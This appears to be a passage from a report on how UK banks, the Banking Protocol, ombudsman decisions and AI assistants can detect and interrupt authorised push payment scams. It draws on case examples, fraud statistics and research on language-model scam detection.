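During the Covid-19 pandemic, the industry extended the scheme to bank transfers that customers make by phone or online. UK Finance's *Finance industry and police team up to stop over £45 million* explains that the bank first asks the customer to visit her local branch, where staff can make further checks and call the police if necessary. If a disability, for example, prevents her from getting there, call centre or online banking staff can alert the local police, who visit her at home.

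The customer with £12,000 is typing to an assistant and may be nowhere near a branch. The scheme can still cover her, but a member of staff has to make the call. The assistant therefore needs to hand her over to someone who knows the Banking Protocol, and an ordinary customer service queue may not be enough.

Asking the customer to travel to a branch delays the payment, which is useful, but the fraudster can stay on the phone throughout the journey and tell her to use the app or another bank instead.

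### What the totals show

The table gives the scheme's results for three years, using figures from UK Finance and, for 2021, from Credit Connect's *Banking Protocol scheme stops £202m of fraud* (2022). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Emergency calls | Money stopped | Arrests | Money stopped per call | Calls per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,240 | £38m | 231 | £8,960 | 18 |
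| 2021 | 10,072 | £60.7m | 162 | £6,030 | 62 |
| 2025 | 12,034 | £58.8m | 136 | £4,890 | 88 |
| October 2016 to end of 2025 | over 81,000 | £433m | 1,662 | about £5,300 | about 49 |

Staff made nearly three times as many calls to the police in 2025 as in 2018, but police made about 40 per cent fewer arrests. Perhaps staff now call on weaker suspicions, which would protect more victims but also produce more false alarms. More of the fraudsters may also be working by phone, so officers who go to a branch can't arrest them there.

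The £58.8m is large beside the £35.8m that APP victims lost through branches in the same year, but the figures cover different things because the scheme also stops cash withdrawals. The £58.8m probably overstates the final saving, since some customers will have later paid another way. The totals also don't show how many calls concerned legitimate payments.

### How specialist teams question a customer

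Santander set up its Break the Spell team in Liverpool in 2021. The team works mostly by phone and takes cases from branches as well as payments that have raised "red flags". It stopped customers from sending £5.2m to fraudsters in 2023, according to Santander's *Don't let scammers break your heart and your bank* (2024). It stopped another £3.5m in the first half of 2025, according to LBC's *Team breaking scams 'spell' stops £3.5m going to criminals* (2025). Both figures come from the bank, which has not published a comparison with customers who had only a standard call.

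PSR's *Impersonation unmasked* describes a case that closely resembles the £12,000 example. Betty, who was 84, tried to pay £21,000 for what she said was building work on behalf of her grandson. Her bank's fraud team contacted her for details, and together they worked out that the "builder" was a scammer. She then told them that someone claiming to be from the bank had asked her to help stop fraud by its own staff. The bank's intervention saved her £42,000 in all.

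Staff need to ask open questions to get past a cover story. A customer who has one can simply say yes to "Is this for building work?", but she has to supply details of her own to answer "How did you find the builder?" Michelle Pilsworth of Santander told the Press Association that customers often begin to doubt the story while explaining it. A romance victim may remember, for example, that the other person once failed to turn up to a meeting.

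Staff can then test the details against what an honest customer would probably know. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, describes a woman who went into a bank in Columbus, Ohio, visibly shaken, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She turned down a cashier's cheque and a wire transfer, and could say little about the boat. The branch manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office and after 20 minutes learned that men posing as a sheriff, a police captain and a judge had told the woman to feed the money into a cryptocurrency machine or face arrest.

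For the £12,000 payment, an employee might ask what work the builder will do, when it starts and whether there is a written quote. A vague answer is a reason to ask another question, but it doesn't prove a scam, because many honest customers know little about their own roof.

Naming the type of scam can help when the customer won't give up her story. An employee might say, "Criminals pretend to be our security team. They ask people to move money to a safe account and to tell us it's for a builder." The customer hears her own phone call described by someone who wasn't on it, which is harder to dismiss than a general warning, and she doesn't have to admit that she lied. Pitts did something similar by asking why the police would want cash put into a machine.

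Staff also need to know whether anyone else is listening. The Ohio woman had left her phone in her car, and when Pitts asked her to fetch it, the fraudster had been on hold for 40 minutes. Pitts said "that's when it clicked" for the woman, who could see no reason for real police officers to wait that long. Telephone staff can ask a customer to end any other call and then ring the bank on the number on her card, but they can't see whether she has done so or whether a second phone is on the table.

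Pausing a payment gives customers time to doubt the fraudster's story. By the time the Santander team rings, some have thought about the bank's first call and decided that the story doesn't sound right. Others need calls and branch visits over days, weeks or even months. The longest cases outlast the bank's statutory power to delay a payment, after which it needs the customer's agreement or a contractual right to refuse.

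Tone also seems to matter. Pitts learned from a training video to let a customer express disbelief without agreeing with it, and Santander's staff tell embarrassed victims that it can happen to anyone. Even then, the Ohio woman was only "99.9 percent sure" until officers at a police station confirmed that there was no warrant for her arrest. The bank opened new accounts for her because she could not remember what she had told the callers. At Santander, some customers change their phone number to stop the fraudster from winning them back.

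### The British Standards Institution's code

Banks also have a written code of good practice for this work. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, published it in 2017 as PAS 17271, *Protecting customers from financial harm as a result of fraud*. BSI says that NatWest sponsored the code and that Barclays, Santander, the Metropolitan Police and National Trading Standards were among those that helped develop it. It covers payments that a customer was deceived into authorising, as well as "financial abuse", typically by someone the customer trusts, such as a relative or carer.

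The code's recommendations are not legally binding. A bank that ignores them does not automatically owe the customer a refund, but the Ombudsman has used the code as evidence of good practice.

Tenet Law's *The Banking Protocol and financial harm* quotes the parts most relevant here. A bank should take "a proactive approach to minimising risks", and should have measures "across all payment channels and products" to detect suspicious activity. The code's examples include:

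- a large payment or withdrawal;
- a payment, or a series of them, to a new payee;
- a sudden change in how the customer uses the account;
- activity that matches a known method of fraud.

When staff or systems detect something suspicious, they should flag it and notify the appropriate colleague. The £12,000 payment fits the first two examples, but many honest payments do too, so the flag has to lead to a conversation.

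The code predates current AI assistants and does not deal with them, but it refers to "all payment channels", so it gives a bank no basis for checking payments less carefully in its app than at the counter.

### Whether training works

The best-known evidence comes from BankSafe, an online course that AARP developed for American bank and credit union staff. It takes about an hour and has the learner act as a teller serving an older customer. AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology piloted it with 1,816 employees from 82 institutions, comparing staff who took the course with a control group over six months.

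Employees with BankSafe training each stopped an average of $865 from leaving customers' accounts, compared with $70 for untrained employees, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019). The totals were $900,915 and $54,384, which implies groups of about 1,040 and 780 employees. The trained group also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents, and its scores on a knowledge test rose by 133 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the untrained group.

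A single case may account for much of the difference in money saved between the trained and untrained groups. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* mentions one customer who avoided losing $500,000. If the trained group's total includes that sum, the remaining cases come to about $385 per employee. That is still five or six times the untrained figure, but well below the twelvefold gain AARP advertises.

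It is also unclear how much of the gain the training caused. Neither AARP's accounts nor Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* mentions random allocation. If keener employees or better-run branches took the course first, they might have prevented more losses even without it. AARP made the course and its BankSafe director co-wrote the evaluation, which is another reason to want an independent repeat of the study.

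The study provides less evidence about APP scams than its headline suggests. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* reports that the culprit was a family member in 70 per cent of the cases that staff halted, and most of the course deals with culprits the victim knows. Questioning a customer whose nephew wants her savings is a different task from questioning one who thinks she is helping the police. The results also measure money that stayed in accounts, which could include legitimate payments that staff stopped by mistake.

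AARP now estimates that organisations using BankSafe have saved $400m, but it bases that figure partly on the average savings in the 2019 study, so the estimate adds little new evidence. A randomised trial would be feasible. In *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 154 trainee health and social care workers to training or a control group, and both groups judged sets of cases before and after the training. A bank could do the same with its staff, using a mix of chats and calls from real scams and from legitimate transactions.

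The BankSafe results make it fairly likely that training leads staff to ask and report more. Staff may need the most help with asking and reporting, because suspicion itself is common. Phelan, O’Donnell and McCarthy (2019), in *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*, surveyed 898 employees of five Irish banks and found that 66.5 per cent had at some point suspected that a customer was suffering financial abuse.

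### When the conversation fails

Some customers hear a good warning and pay anyway. The PSR's *Intercepting impersonation fraudsters* describes Georgina, who was 85 and spending time in hospital with her dying husband. A caller posing as her bank told her to move her money to a safe account. The bank's fraud system raised an alert, and the bank asked her to come into her branch. Staff there warned her, but she was convinced the payments were genuine and approved them. She made five payments over four days, totalling more than £100,000.

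Other victims lie to staff, as Dr Philipp did to the cashier at Barclays. Santander advises customers never to lie to their bank about a payment. This is sensible, but it is unlikely to sway a victim who thinks the bank's staff are the criminals.

Staff can fail too, by following a script without listening to the answers. If the form asks for the purpose of the payment and the customer says "building work", an employee can tick the box, read out the warning about dishonest builders and move on. The Ombudsman has criticised such questioning. In the United States, a customer who lost $390,000 makes a similar complaint, alleging in a lawsuit that employees of the bank PNC missed warning signs during two transactions on consecutive days, according to PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026). No court has yet accepted that allegation.

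Branch staff see only about 1 per cent of APP scam payments, which is the biggest limit on their ability to intervene. Santander had 444 branches for about 14 million active customers at the end of 2023, or one for every 31,500. Computer Weekly warned in 2020 that fraudsters would target vulnerable people online as banks closed branches and pushed customers towards digital services. Closures also weaken the telephone version of the Banking Protocol, because its first step is to ask the customer to visit her branch.

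### What an assistant would need to do the teller's job

The teller's task has five functions. The table lists what a bank would have to give its assistant for each, using the £12,000 request as the test case.

| Function | What a good teller does | What the assistant would need |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Compares the request with the customer's habits, and sees that she is frightened or has a phone to her ear | Her payment history, the bank's fraud score, notes from branch and telephone staff, and any police notice that she is vulnerable. It would also need some substitute for seeing her, such as a signal that she is on a call. |
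| Ask | Takes her somewhere private and asks open questions, each one based on her last answer | Permission to ask before it raises the limit, questions that change with her answers, and a way to get her off the phone and on to a line the bank trusts |
| Disbelieve | Treats "building work" as a claim to check, without accusing her of lying | Instructions not to treat her stated purpose as settled, facts to compare it with, and authority to withhold the higher limit when her answers don't fit |
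| Pause | Keeps her talking, holds the transaction and leaves a note for colleagues | The power to leave the limit unchanged and to request a hold that also applies in branches and on the phone, with staff who can record the grounds and quickly release an honest payment |
| Call for help | Fetches a colleague or dials 999, and stays with her until the police arrive | An immediate handover, with the full chat, to someone who can use the Banking Protocol and find out where she is. If nobody is free, the limit should stay where it is until somebody is. |

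## How the Financial Ombudsman judges an intervention

If a bank rejects a customer's complaint that it should have stopped a scam, she can take the dispute to the Ombudsman for free. An investigator gives a first view. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision, which binds the bank if the customer accepts it.

### The fair and reasonable test

The law requires an ombudsman to decide what is, in their opinion, "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case" (HM Treasury, *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service*, 2026). They take into account the law, regulators' rules and guidance, codes of practice and, where appropriate, good industry practice (TLT, *FOS confirms major overhaul of the complaints process*).

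Because the law is only one of the things an ombudsman considers, a customer can win a complaint that a court would have to dismiss after *Philipp*. An ombudsman can hold the bank to the Consumer Duty, which the customer cannot sue under, and to the BSI code, which is not law. According to TLW Solicitors (2025), a firm that acts for scam victims, banks should normally carry out payment instructions promptly, but they should also make further checks on payments that might be APP fraud, and even delay or decline them. This has counted as good industry practice since 2017.

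The reimbursement rules now settle many claims without anyone asking whether the bank should have intervened. That question matters most for payments the rules don't cover, such as card payments and transfers to the customer's own cryptocurrency account. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, consumers reported about 438,300 scam claims in the 18 months to March 2026, of which the rules covered 301,500.

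For a payment outside the rules, an ombudsman broadly asks four questions, in this order:

1. Was the payment unusual or risky enough for the bank to step in?
2. If so, was the bank's intervention proportionate to the risk?
3. If not, would a better one have prevented the loss?
4. Should the customer bear part of the loss because she was careless?

The cases below all concern Revolut. It deals with customers mainly through its app, so its disputes are a good guide to the disputes AI assistants will cause. It also received the most APP complaints of any firm in 2024, with 3,242 against 2,344 for Monzo and 1,704 for Barclays, according to figures that Which? obtained and Payment Expert (2025) reported.

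### Whether the payment called for action

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6299172*, the ombudsman would not have expected Revolut to make extra checks before Mr F's first payment. But the ombudsman thought Revolut should have intervened before the second payment and a third that he attempted, because both were large and going to cryptocurrency, which carries a known fraud risk.

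The size and destination of the payment were enough for the Ombudsman here. They would have mattered little in court, because Lord Leggatt thought a bank need not alert a customer to facts she already knows.

A series of payments can also look suspicious when no single one does. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5715101*, Mr A complained that Revolut had let his first five payments through without asking him any questions, even though four were made on the same day. His account was new, and large sums were arriving and going straight out. A new account has no history to compare a payment with, so a complaint like his has to rely on the pattern of payments.

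The customer with £12,000 would have little trouble with this question. Her request to the assistant for a higher limit is part of the pattern, even though it moves no money.

### What counts as proportionate

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5519982* shows how the right response can change during one scam. The investigator thought Miss O's first payment called for a written warning tailored to her circumstances, but not a conversation with a member of staff. Revolut gave her a tailored warning during the second payment, to a Spanish pool club, and she went ahead anyway. The investigator thought a member of staff should then have intervened, and that this would have stopped the scam.

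The investigator proposed that Revolut refund only the third payment. Miss O would get nothing for the first, because a tailored warning had failed to stop the second and so would probably have failed to stop the first. Revolut had already recovered the second through chargeback, the process for reversing card payments. Miss O rejected the proposal and asked for an ombudsman's decision, so the investigator's view was not final.

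Automated warnings can be fairly specific. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5759689*, Revolut told Mr V before his £3,500 payment that something did not look right and that its system had identified a potential scam. It stressed that he should answer its questions honestly, and raised the possibility that someone was pressing him to hide something. This warning fits a safe account scam much better than a reminder to check who you are paying, and an assistant could easily send the same words.

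Customers often argue that automated questions were not enough. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5747806*, Mrs C complained of small, muted grey text and of questions that only confirmed her earlier answers. In *DRN-5367350*, Ms Z argued that fraudsters can easily adapt to standard questions. The customer in *DRN-5793964* thought it unreasonable to rely on her answers alone while fraudsters had her under extreme psychological control.

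These are the customers' arguments, not findings. A bank could address the first two with an assistant that makes warnings prominent and bases each question on the customer's last answer. The third is harder, because better questions still depend on what the customer is willing to tell the bank.

Bank staff do not always have to intervene by phone. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5689984*, Mr D thought things might have gone differently if he could have spoken to Revolut by phone. The ombudsman replied that Revolut is an app-based provider whose agents would normally discuss payments through the app. A bank with call centres and branches could not rely on that reasoning so easily if it kept a suspected victim in a chat window.

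### Whether a better intervention would have worked

Many complaints fail on causation. The ombudsman has to decide whether a proportionate intervention would, more likely than not, have uncovered the scam. If not, the customer gets nothing, however poor the bank's questions were. A one-in-four chance of uncovering the scam is therefore not enough, though in a court claim over a bank's failure to recall a payment, a one-in-four chance of recovering the money could entitle the customer to a quarter of the loss.

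Mr D lost on this point because he had given Revolut misleading answers, and the ombudsman thought he would probably have continued to do so even if Revolut had asked more open or probing questions. A proportionate intervention would therefore not have prevented his loss.

The result is hard on victims of a skilful fraudster, because the more thoroughly he coaches them, the weaker their complaint becomes. It also depends on predicting what the customer would have said next, and that prediction could be wrong. Betty, who was 84, also began with a cover story, about a builder who didn't exist, but her bank's fraud team got the truth out of her. Still, an ombudsman has to judge the particular customer, and a record of repeated false answers is the best evidence for the prediction.

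By contrast, the Ombudsman upheld Mrs R's complaint. Revolut had argued that she would have ignored its warnings. Her representative at TLW Solicitors replied that she would have been honest about what the payments were for, since she did not know she was being scammed. TLW has an interest in publicising its successes, but the argument is a good one for any customer with no cover story, because somebody who believes in an investment has no reason to hide it from her bank.

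A bank cannot win a complaint simply by showing that an in-app chat took place, and the customer must show more than that the chat was bad. In Mr F's case, Revolut showed him automated warnings, referred him to its in-app chat and declined one of his payments, but the ombudsman still had to consider whether a proportionate intervention would have revealed the scam.

### Sharing the loss with a careless customer

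Even if the bank should have prevented the loss, an ombudsman can make the customer bear part of it. The Financial Ombudsman Service says it considers whether consumers did enough to protect themselves. Ordinary carelessness can reduce an ombudsman's award, whereas under the reimbursement rules only gross negligence counts against the customer.

The bank is also responsible only from the point when it should have stepped in. Suppose a customer sends £1,000, then £4,000, then £12,000 to a fake investment through her own cryptocurrency account. If the ombudsman thinks that the bank should have stopped only the third payment and that she was equally to blame, she gets £6,000 of the £17,000 she lost. If the bank should have stopped the second payment as well, she gets £8,000.

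The customer in a safe account scam thought she was following her own bank's instructions, so her compensation would probably be reduced less for carelessness than that of someone who had believed in a guaranteed return of 20 per cent a month. Her lie about building work would count against her, but mostly on causation. An ombudsman who had already found that good questions would have uncovered the truth despite the lie might not want to penalise her heavily for it.

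### What this means for an assistant

There is no known decision in which a chatbot asked the questions, so banks have to reason from cases about automated warnings and human agents.

A tailored message from an assistant should be enough for a payment that is only moderately unusual, provided the customer's replies make sense. A customer sending £900 to a new payee for a sofa might need one question about where she saw it and a warning about fake sellers. If she replies that she tried it in the shop, the bank has little reason to involve anyone else.

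Miss O's case suggests that the assistant should hand over to a member of staff when a customer dismisses a specific warning and the risk remains. A handover also makes sense when her answers conflict. Suppose the fraudster tells the customer with £12,000 to send it first to a new account in her own name at another bank. If she tells the assistant she is paying a builder but enters her own name as the payee, a member of staff should speak to her before the money leaves. The reimbursement rules would not cover that first transfer, so a complaint to the Ombudsman might be her only realistic claim against the first bank.

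It is unclear whether a conversation with an assistant could count as the human intervention that Miss O's investigator had in mind. A bank could argue that a person is useful because they can ask follow-up questions, which an assistant can also do. An ombudsman might answer that some customers will admit to a person what they would not type to a machine. Until an ombudsman decides this, a bank would be unwise to rely on its assistant instead of staff in high-risk cases.

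Assistants may also raise the standard expected of banks for smaller payments. Having an employee question every customer who sends £2,000 to a new payee would be slow and expensive, so a bank can reasonably call it disproportionate. That argument is weaker when the bank's assistant is already talking to the customer and could ask one more question in a few seconds.

A chat transcript proves what the bank told the customer. It also makes it easier to judge whether a better intervention would have prevented the loss, which can help either side. If the customer gave detailed false answers to three questions, the bank can argue that she would have answered a fourth falsely too, as in Mr D's case. If she wrote "he says I have to be quick" and the assistant replied with instructions for raising her limit, she has good evidence that a trained person would have noticed the warning sign.

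The ombudsman needs to see the whole transcript of a customer's chat with the assistant. Late or missing evidence delays the investigator's first view by more than three weeks on average, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026). The Ombudsman planned to gather information earlier in a pilot covering fraud and scam cases from October 2026, but around a quarter of people in a YouGov survey said earlier requests could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. The bank holds the chat, so the bank should supply it, along with any fraud warnings it had at the time.

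### Hindsight, consistency and the new test

Financial firms have long objected that the Ombudsman's discretion makes its decisions hard to predict. BCLP (2026), a law firm that responded to the recent consultations on reform, describes the Ombudsman as an entity "that many now view as problematic". The government also heard concerns that the Ombudsman's test was too loosely tied to the FCA's standards. It wants to stop the Ombudsman acting as a "quasi-regulator".

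The Financial Ombudsman says it judges conduct by the standards that applied at the time, in response to the criticism that ombudsmen judge old conduct by new standards. It amended its rules from 1 October 2026 to make this explicit. It described the change as only a clarification, so the amended rules also apply to existing complaints. A bank whose assistant asked no questions in 2025 should therefore not lose a case because most assistants ask them in 2027.

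The amendment leaves in place a form of hindsight that is harder to remove, because every scam complaint concerns a payment that turned out badly. The ombudsman does not see the hundreds of similar payments to honest roofers that the bank was right to let through. Asking first whether the payment looked unusual at the time is a partial safeguard. Banks could strengthen it by showing how many legitimate payments the same check would have stopped.

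Mr D and Mrs R got opposite results on the same question, but they had given their banks different reasons to trust or doubt them. Some variation is inevitable when the Ombudsman looks at each case individually. Consumer groups told the government that this flexibility helps people whom firms have treated unfairly, and some doubted that the test caused enough trouble to justify changing it.

The government's Financial Services and Markets Bill would change how the Ombudsman judges firms. An ombudsman would have to find that a firm acted fairly and reasonably if it had complied with the relevant FCA rules. The Chief Ombudsman would take overall responsibility for decisions, and the Ombudsman and the FCA would publish regular reports on how particular types of complaint are likely to be decided. The Bill entered the Lords in May 2026 and was in the Commons by late November, according to UK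 Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

Critics think the change would let firms off too lightly. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill Debate*, a speaker in the Lords objected that the Ombudsman would have to side with firms that had "ticked the right boxes". The Centre for Responsible Credit says the new test offers a much narrower pathway to redress.

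The new test's effect on assistants depends largely on how the law treats the Consumer Duty. The Duty prescribes few specific steps, so an ombudsman deciding whether a bank put "appropriate friction" in front of a £12,000 payment would have to ask much the same questions as now. But HM Treasury plans a power to exclude particular rules from the test or treat them differently, and gives the Duty as an example of where that power might matter. The law firm Osborne Clarke regards this as a material gap for firms, along with the lack of a formal route of appeal.

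The Ombudsman may also stop listing good industry practice among the things it considers. It proposed this change, but consumer groups objected, and it has kept the reference while Parliament debates the Bill. Scam victims have more to lose than most complainants if the reference is removed, because the expectation that banks will question suspicious payments developed partly as good practice.

Under another planned change, the Ombudsman would have to ask the FCA for its view when a rule is ambiguous or a complaint raises an issue that could affect many customers. That could help establish whether an assistant's questions can replace a person's. An answer from the FCA would save banks from spending years trying to infer one from individual decisions, though the customer whose complaint raised the question might have to wait longer for her money.

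Most respondents to the government's consultation also wanted the Ombudsman to be freer to leave very complex cases to other bodies, such as the courts, and many said fraud cases can be complex. A customer who ordered the payment herself could then lose a reasonable chance of a refund and be left with a court claim that *Philipp* rules out.

### How many customers complain, and how many win

The Ombudsman's figures for scams cover different periods and define the problem in different ways.

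| Period | All fraud and scam complaints | Complaints about payments the customer authorised |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | about 8,800 | 4,752 (APP scams) |
| April to June 2025 | 6,800 | 3,400 (APP scams) |
| Whole of 2025 | 31,300 | about 20,000 (APP scams and card payments) |

APP complaints fell by 28 per cent between the two spring quarters. The reimbursement rules may have contributed, but in April 2025 the Ombudsman also began charging professional representatives, such as claims firms, for the cases they bring. The Ombudsman's figures cannot separate the two effects.

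Complaints may be rising again. Customers made 8,900 complaints about current accounts between April and June 2026, up from 7,800 a year earlier, and half of them concerned fraud and scams (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). In the latest half-year, April to September, the Ombudsman received 110,500 complaints on all subjects, including 74,900 about banking and credit (Professional Adviser, *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September*, 2026).

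The success rates for APP scam complaints date from April to June 2024, when the Ombudsman upheld 49 per cent of cases under the voluntary refund code that preceded the current rules and 36 per cent of those outside it, according to FStech's *Fraud and scam complaints reach ‘highest ever’ level*. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* gives a rate of 30 per cent across all products for the year to March 2026, but that figure includes complaints about unrelated products such as car finance and travel insurance.

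Individual firms' results are also hard to interpret, because a bank can improve its rate either by treating customers better or by settling its weakest cases before they reach the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman found against Monzo in 34 per cent of 3,372 fraud cases in one year, the highest share among major banks with many complaints, according to Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests*. For a customer whose payment falls outside the refund rules, the 36 per cent figure from 2024 is probably the closest guide to her chances, but it predates most of today's assistants.

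## Whether an assistant can recognise a scam and change the customer's mind

An ombudsman may ask whether a better intervention would have prevented a loss. To prevent one, an assistant has to recognise that a payment is probably a scam and then persuade the customer, who trusts the fraudster, not to pay. Language models, the software behind most new assistants, are good at recognising scams when they can read the fraudster's words. A bank's assistant rarely can, because it sees only what the customer tells it. There is much less evidence that an assistant can change a victim's mind.

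### What the system takes in and produces

Banks already score payments with transaction-risk models. These models compare a payment with the customer's past behaviour and look for unusual combinations, such as a large sum going to a new payee an hour after the customer raised her limit. In a US survey by PYMNTS, 70 per cent of financial institutions used behavioural analytics and 61 per cent used machine learning or AI. A £12,000 payment to a new payee may get the same score whether the payee is a roofer or a fraudster.

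A language model can use evidence that a risk model does not use, such as a customer writing "he says I have to stay on the line". A bank can combine the two by having the language model turn the conversation into data for the risk model. *CASE* (Jaipuria, Gatto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Google built for Google Pay in India. When a user reports fraud, an AI interviewer asks how the scammer made contact and what happened next. A second model converts the transcript into a record with fixed fields, including whether the user fell for a scam, what type it was and where it began. Human reviewers and risk models then use the records.

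In a sample of 3,000 live conversations, the system's records matched human reviewers' judgements 83.8 per cent of the time on whether there had been a scam, and 75.1 per cent of the time on its type. Google projects that the extra information will increase the share of scams its systems detect by 21 per cent. But these users had already realised that something was wrong, and in over 45 per cent of conversations they answered three or more follow-up questions. If a customer gave the same system a cover story about building work, it would record the building work instead of the scam.

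A bank could use the same method before a payment. In the £12,000 case, a high risk score would prompt the assistant to ask questions before raising the limit. The language model might record that the customer says the payment is for building work, has no written quote and got the account details over the phone. The risk model would recalculate its score using those answers and the Confirmation of Payee result. A mismatch would raise the score, but a match should lower it only slightly. The system would then choose whether to raise the limit, ask another question or hand over to staff, and give reasons that staff can check.

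The phone call would be the most useful evidence. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, built a system that scores a call from its audio, first after 10 seconds and then every two seconds. Given one scam call and one legitimate call, it scored the scam higher more than 99 per cent of the time. But the test used 320 scripted dialogues in synthetic voices, which are much cleaner than real calls. A bank has no access to its customers' calls, so the software would have to run on the phone or the mobile network, presumably with the customer's consent.

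### How well language models recognise scams

The results depend heavily on the test. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) gave nine older models 2,742 real messages and posts to sort into "scam", "clean" and "uncertain". The best two, from OpenAI and Meta, got about 65 per cent right. This score is less poor than it looks, because human labellers had marked 802 of the samples "uncertain" for lack of information, such as the sender's address, that a better model would not have had either.

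Whole conversations contain more evidence than single messages. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, tested a system on 128 scam conversations, 110 of them real, and 150 harmless ones. The system keeps a running summary of the conversation and checks more often as its threat rating rises.

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 571 real Korean phone scams in which the caller posed as a prosecutor and, for comparison, conversations in which a genuine police officer summons someone. Safe account scams pose a similar problem, because the caller also claims to be an official.

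| Test | System | Scams missed | Genuine conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adnan and colleagues | Full system with running summary | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Adnan and colleagues | Single request to a language model | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Adnan and colleagues | Last six messages only | 39.1% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | about 0% | about 20% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 0% | about 58% |
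| Kim and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 0% | about 66% |
| Kim and colleagues | Small Korean model trained on these scams | about 2% | about 2% |

Kim and colleagues report errors as a share of all answers. The percentages in the table are based on the assumption that half of the test conversations were genuine, as in their full dataset.

The general-purpose models in the Korean test missed almost no scams, but they also flagged many real police officers as scammers. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. The small model's result suggests that examples of the particular scam can matter more than the model's size, and a bank has such examples in its own fraud cases.

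Remembering earlier messages also helps an assistant recognise a scam. Adnan and colleagues ran their system on 83 real romance scams with a median length of 469 messages. It detected all of them, half by the sixth message. A version that judged only the last six messages detected 48 per cent. If a bank's customer asked on Monday how to withdraw her savings early and on Thursday how to raise her limit, an assistant that starts afresh each time would miss the connection.

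The 2.7 per cent false alarm rate was measured mostly on everyday conversations that look nothing like scams. Adnan and colleagues also wrote 76 harmless conversations that begin as a scam might, such as with a message from a recruiter or a relative who needs money. The system flagged five of them, or 6.6 per cent. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 15 per cent.

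Both sets of tests included the fraudster's side of the conversation. The chat about the £12,000 payment includes the fraudster's words only if the customer repeats them, so a bank should expect to miss more scams than the table suggests.

Models are worse at judging when a scam is about to reach the payment stage. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 11,573 conversations from reports to the US Better Business Bureau, mainly to test whether models could tell when a scammer was about to ask for money or information. Four general-purpose language models did worse than a simple formula based only on the number of exchanges so far. A much smaller model trained on the data did best. This is a serious weakness in software that monitors a romance scam for months, but it matters less for a bank, because the customer usually raises the subject of money herself.

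A persistent fraudster may also eventually deceive a model. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 8,564 fraudulent messages. If a model asked for more details, follow-up messages added official-sounding background, then a deadline and finally an emotional appeal. The models' overall success at identifying the fraud ranged from 39 to 93 per cent.

How often each model resisted scams depended heavily on the role the researchers gave it. As an ordinary assistant, GPT-4o resisted 96 per cent of impersonation scams, but only 77 per cent when it played the person receiving the message. For fake job adverts, the same change of role cut the rate from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. A bank's assistant is closer to the first role, since it advises the potential victim. But the bank's instructions also give it a role, so good results for the underlying model may not carry over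 to the finished assistant.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when scams are rare. Suppose a bank handles one million payments, of which 100 are scams. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the scams and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate payments, so it flags 90 scams and about 10,000 legitimate payments. The assistant then questions every flagged customer and clears 95 per cent of the false alarms, but also 20 per cent of the real scams. That leaves 72 scams and about 500 legitimate payments still flagged.

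| Stage | Scams | Legitimate payments | Share that are scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after questions | 72 | about 500 | about 13% |

The starting rate of 100 in a million is realistic. Frontier Economics found that APP scams took £116 of every £1m sent, although that is a share of the value of payments, not their number.

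After the first stage, fewer than one flagged payment in 100 is a scam, so refusing them all would be indefensible. The questions raise the proportion to about one in eight. That is high enough to justify a call from a member of staff, but most of the people called will still be making genuine payments. The two stages together miss 28 scams, 10 because the detector did not flag them and 18 because the victims gave convincing answers.

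If each call takes 20 minutes, staff would spend about 190 hours on the remaining 572 cases. The 72 scams would be worth about £80,000 at the 2025 average of £1,110 per APP scam payment. If staff persuaded every victim, the bank would prevent about £420 of losses per hour of staff time. If they persuaded only half, it would prevent about £210 per hour, which would probably still cover the cost of the staff.

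The second stage helps only if it brings in new information. If the assistant only rereads the payment data that triggered the alert, it will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes. Asking about a written quote is more useful because an honest customer can often produce one.

The published error rates lead to a similar result. If the assistant caught 98 per cent of the 90 flagged scams and wrongly kept 6.6 per cent of the legitimate payments flagged, as in the tests by Adnan and colleagues, about 12 per cent of the remaining alerts would be scams. The 98 per cent figure is the doubtful one, because it comes from conversations in which the fraudster's words were visible.

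### Whether warnings change anyone's mind

*SCRIPTMIND* also includes the trial of warnings most relevant to a live phone scam. Kim and colleagues had 98 people listen to a simulated call from someone who might or might not be a real prosecutor, and rate their suspicion at five stages. One group had no help. A second saw a single AI warning when the caller asked for financial information. Throughout the call, a third saw the AI's predictions of what the caller would say next.

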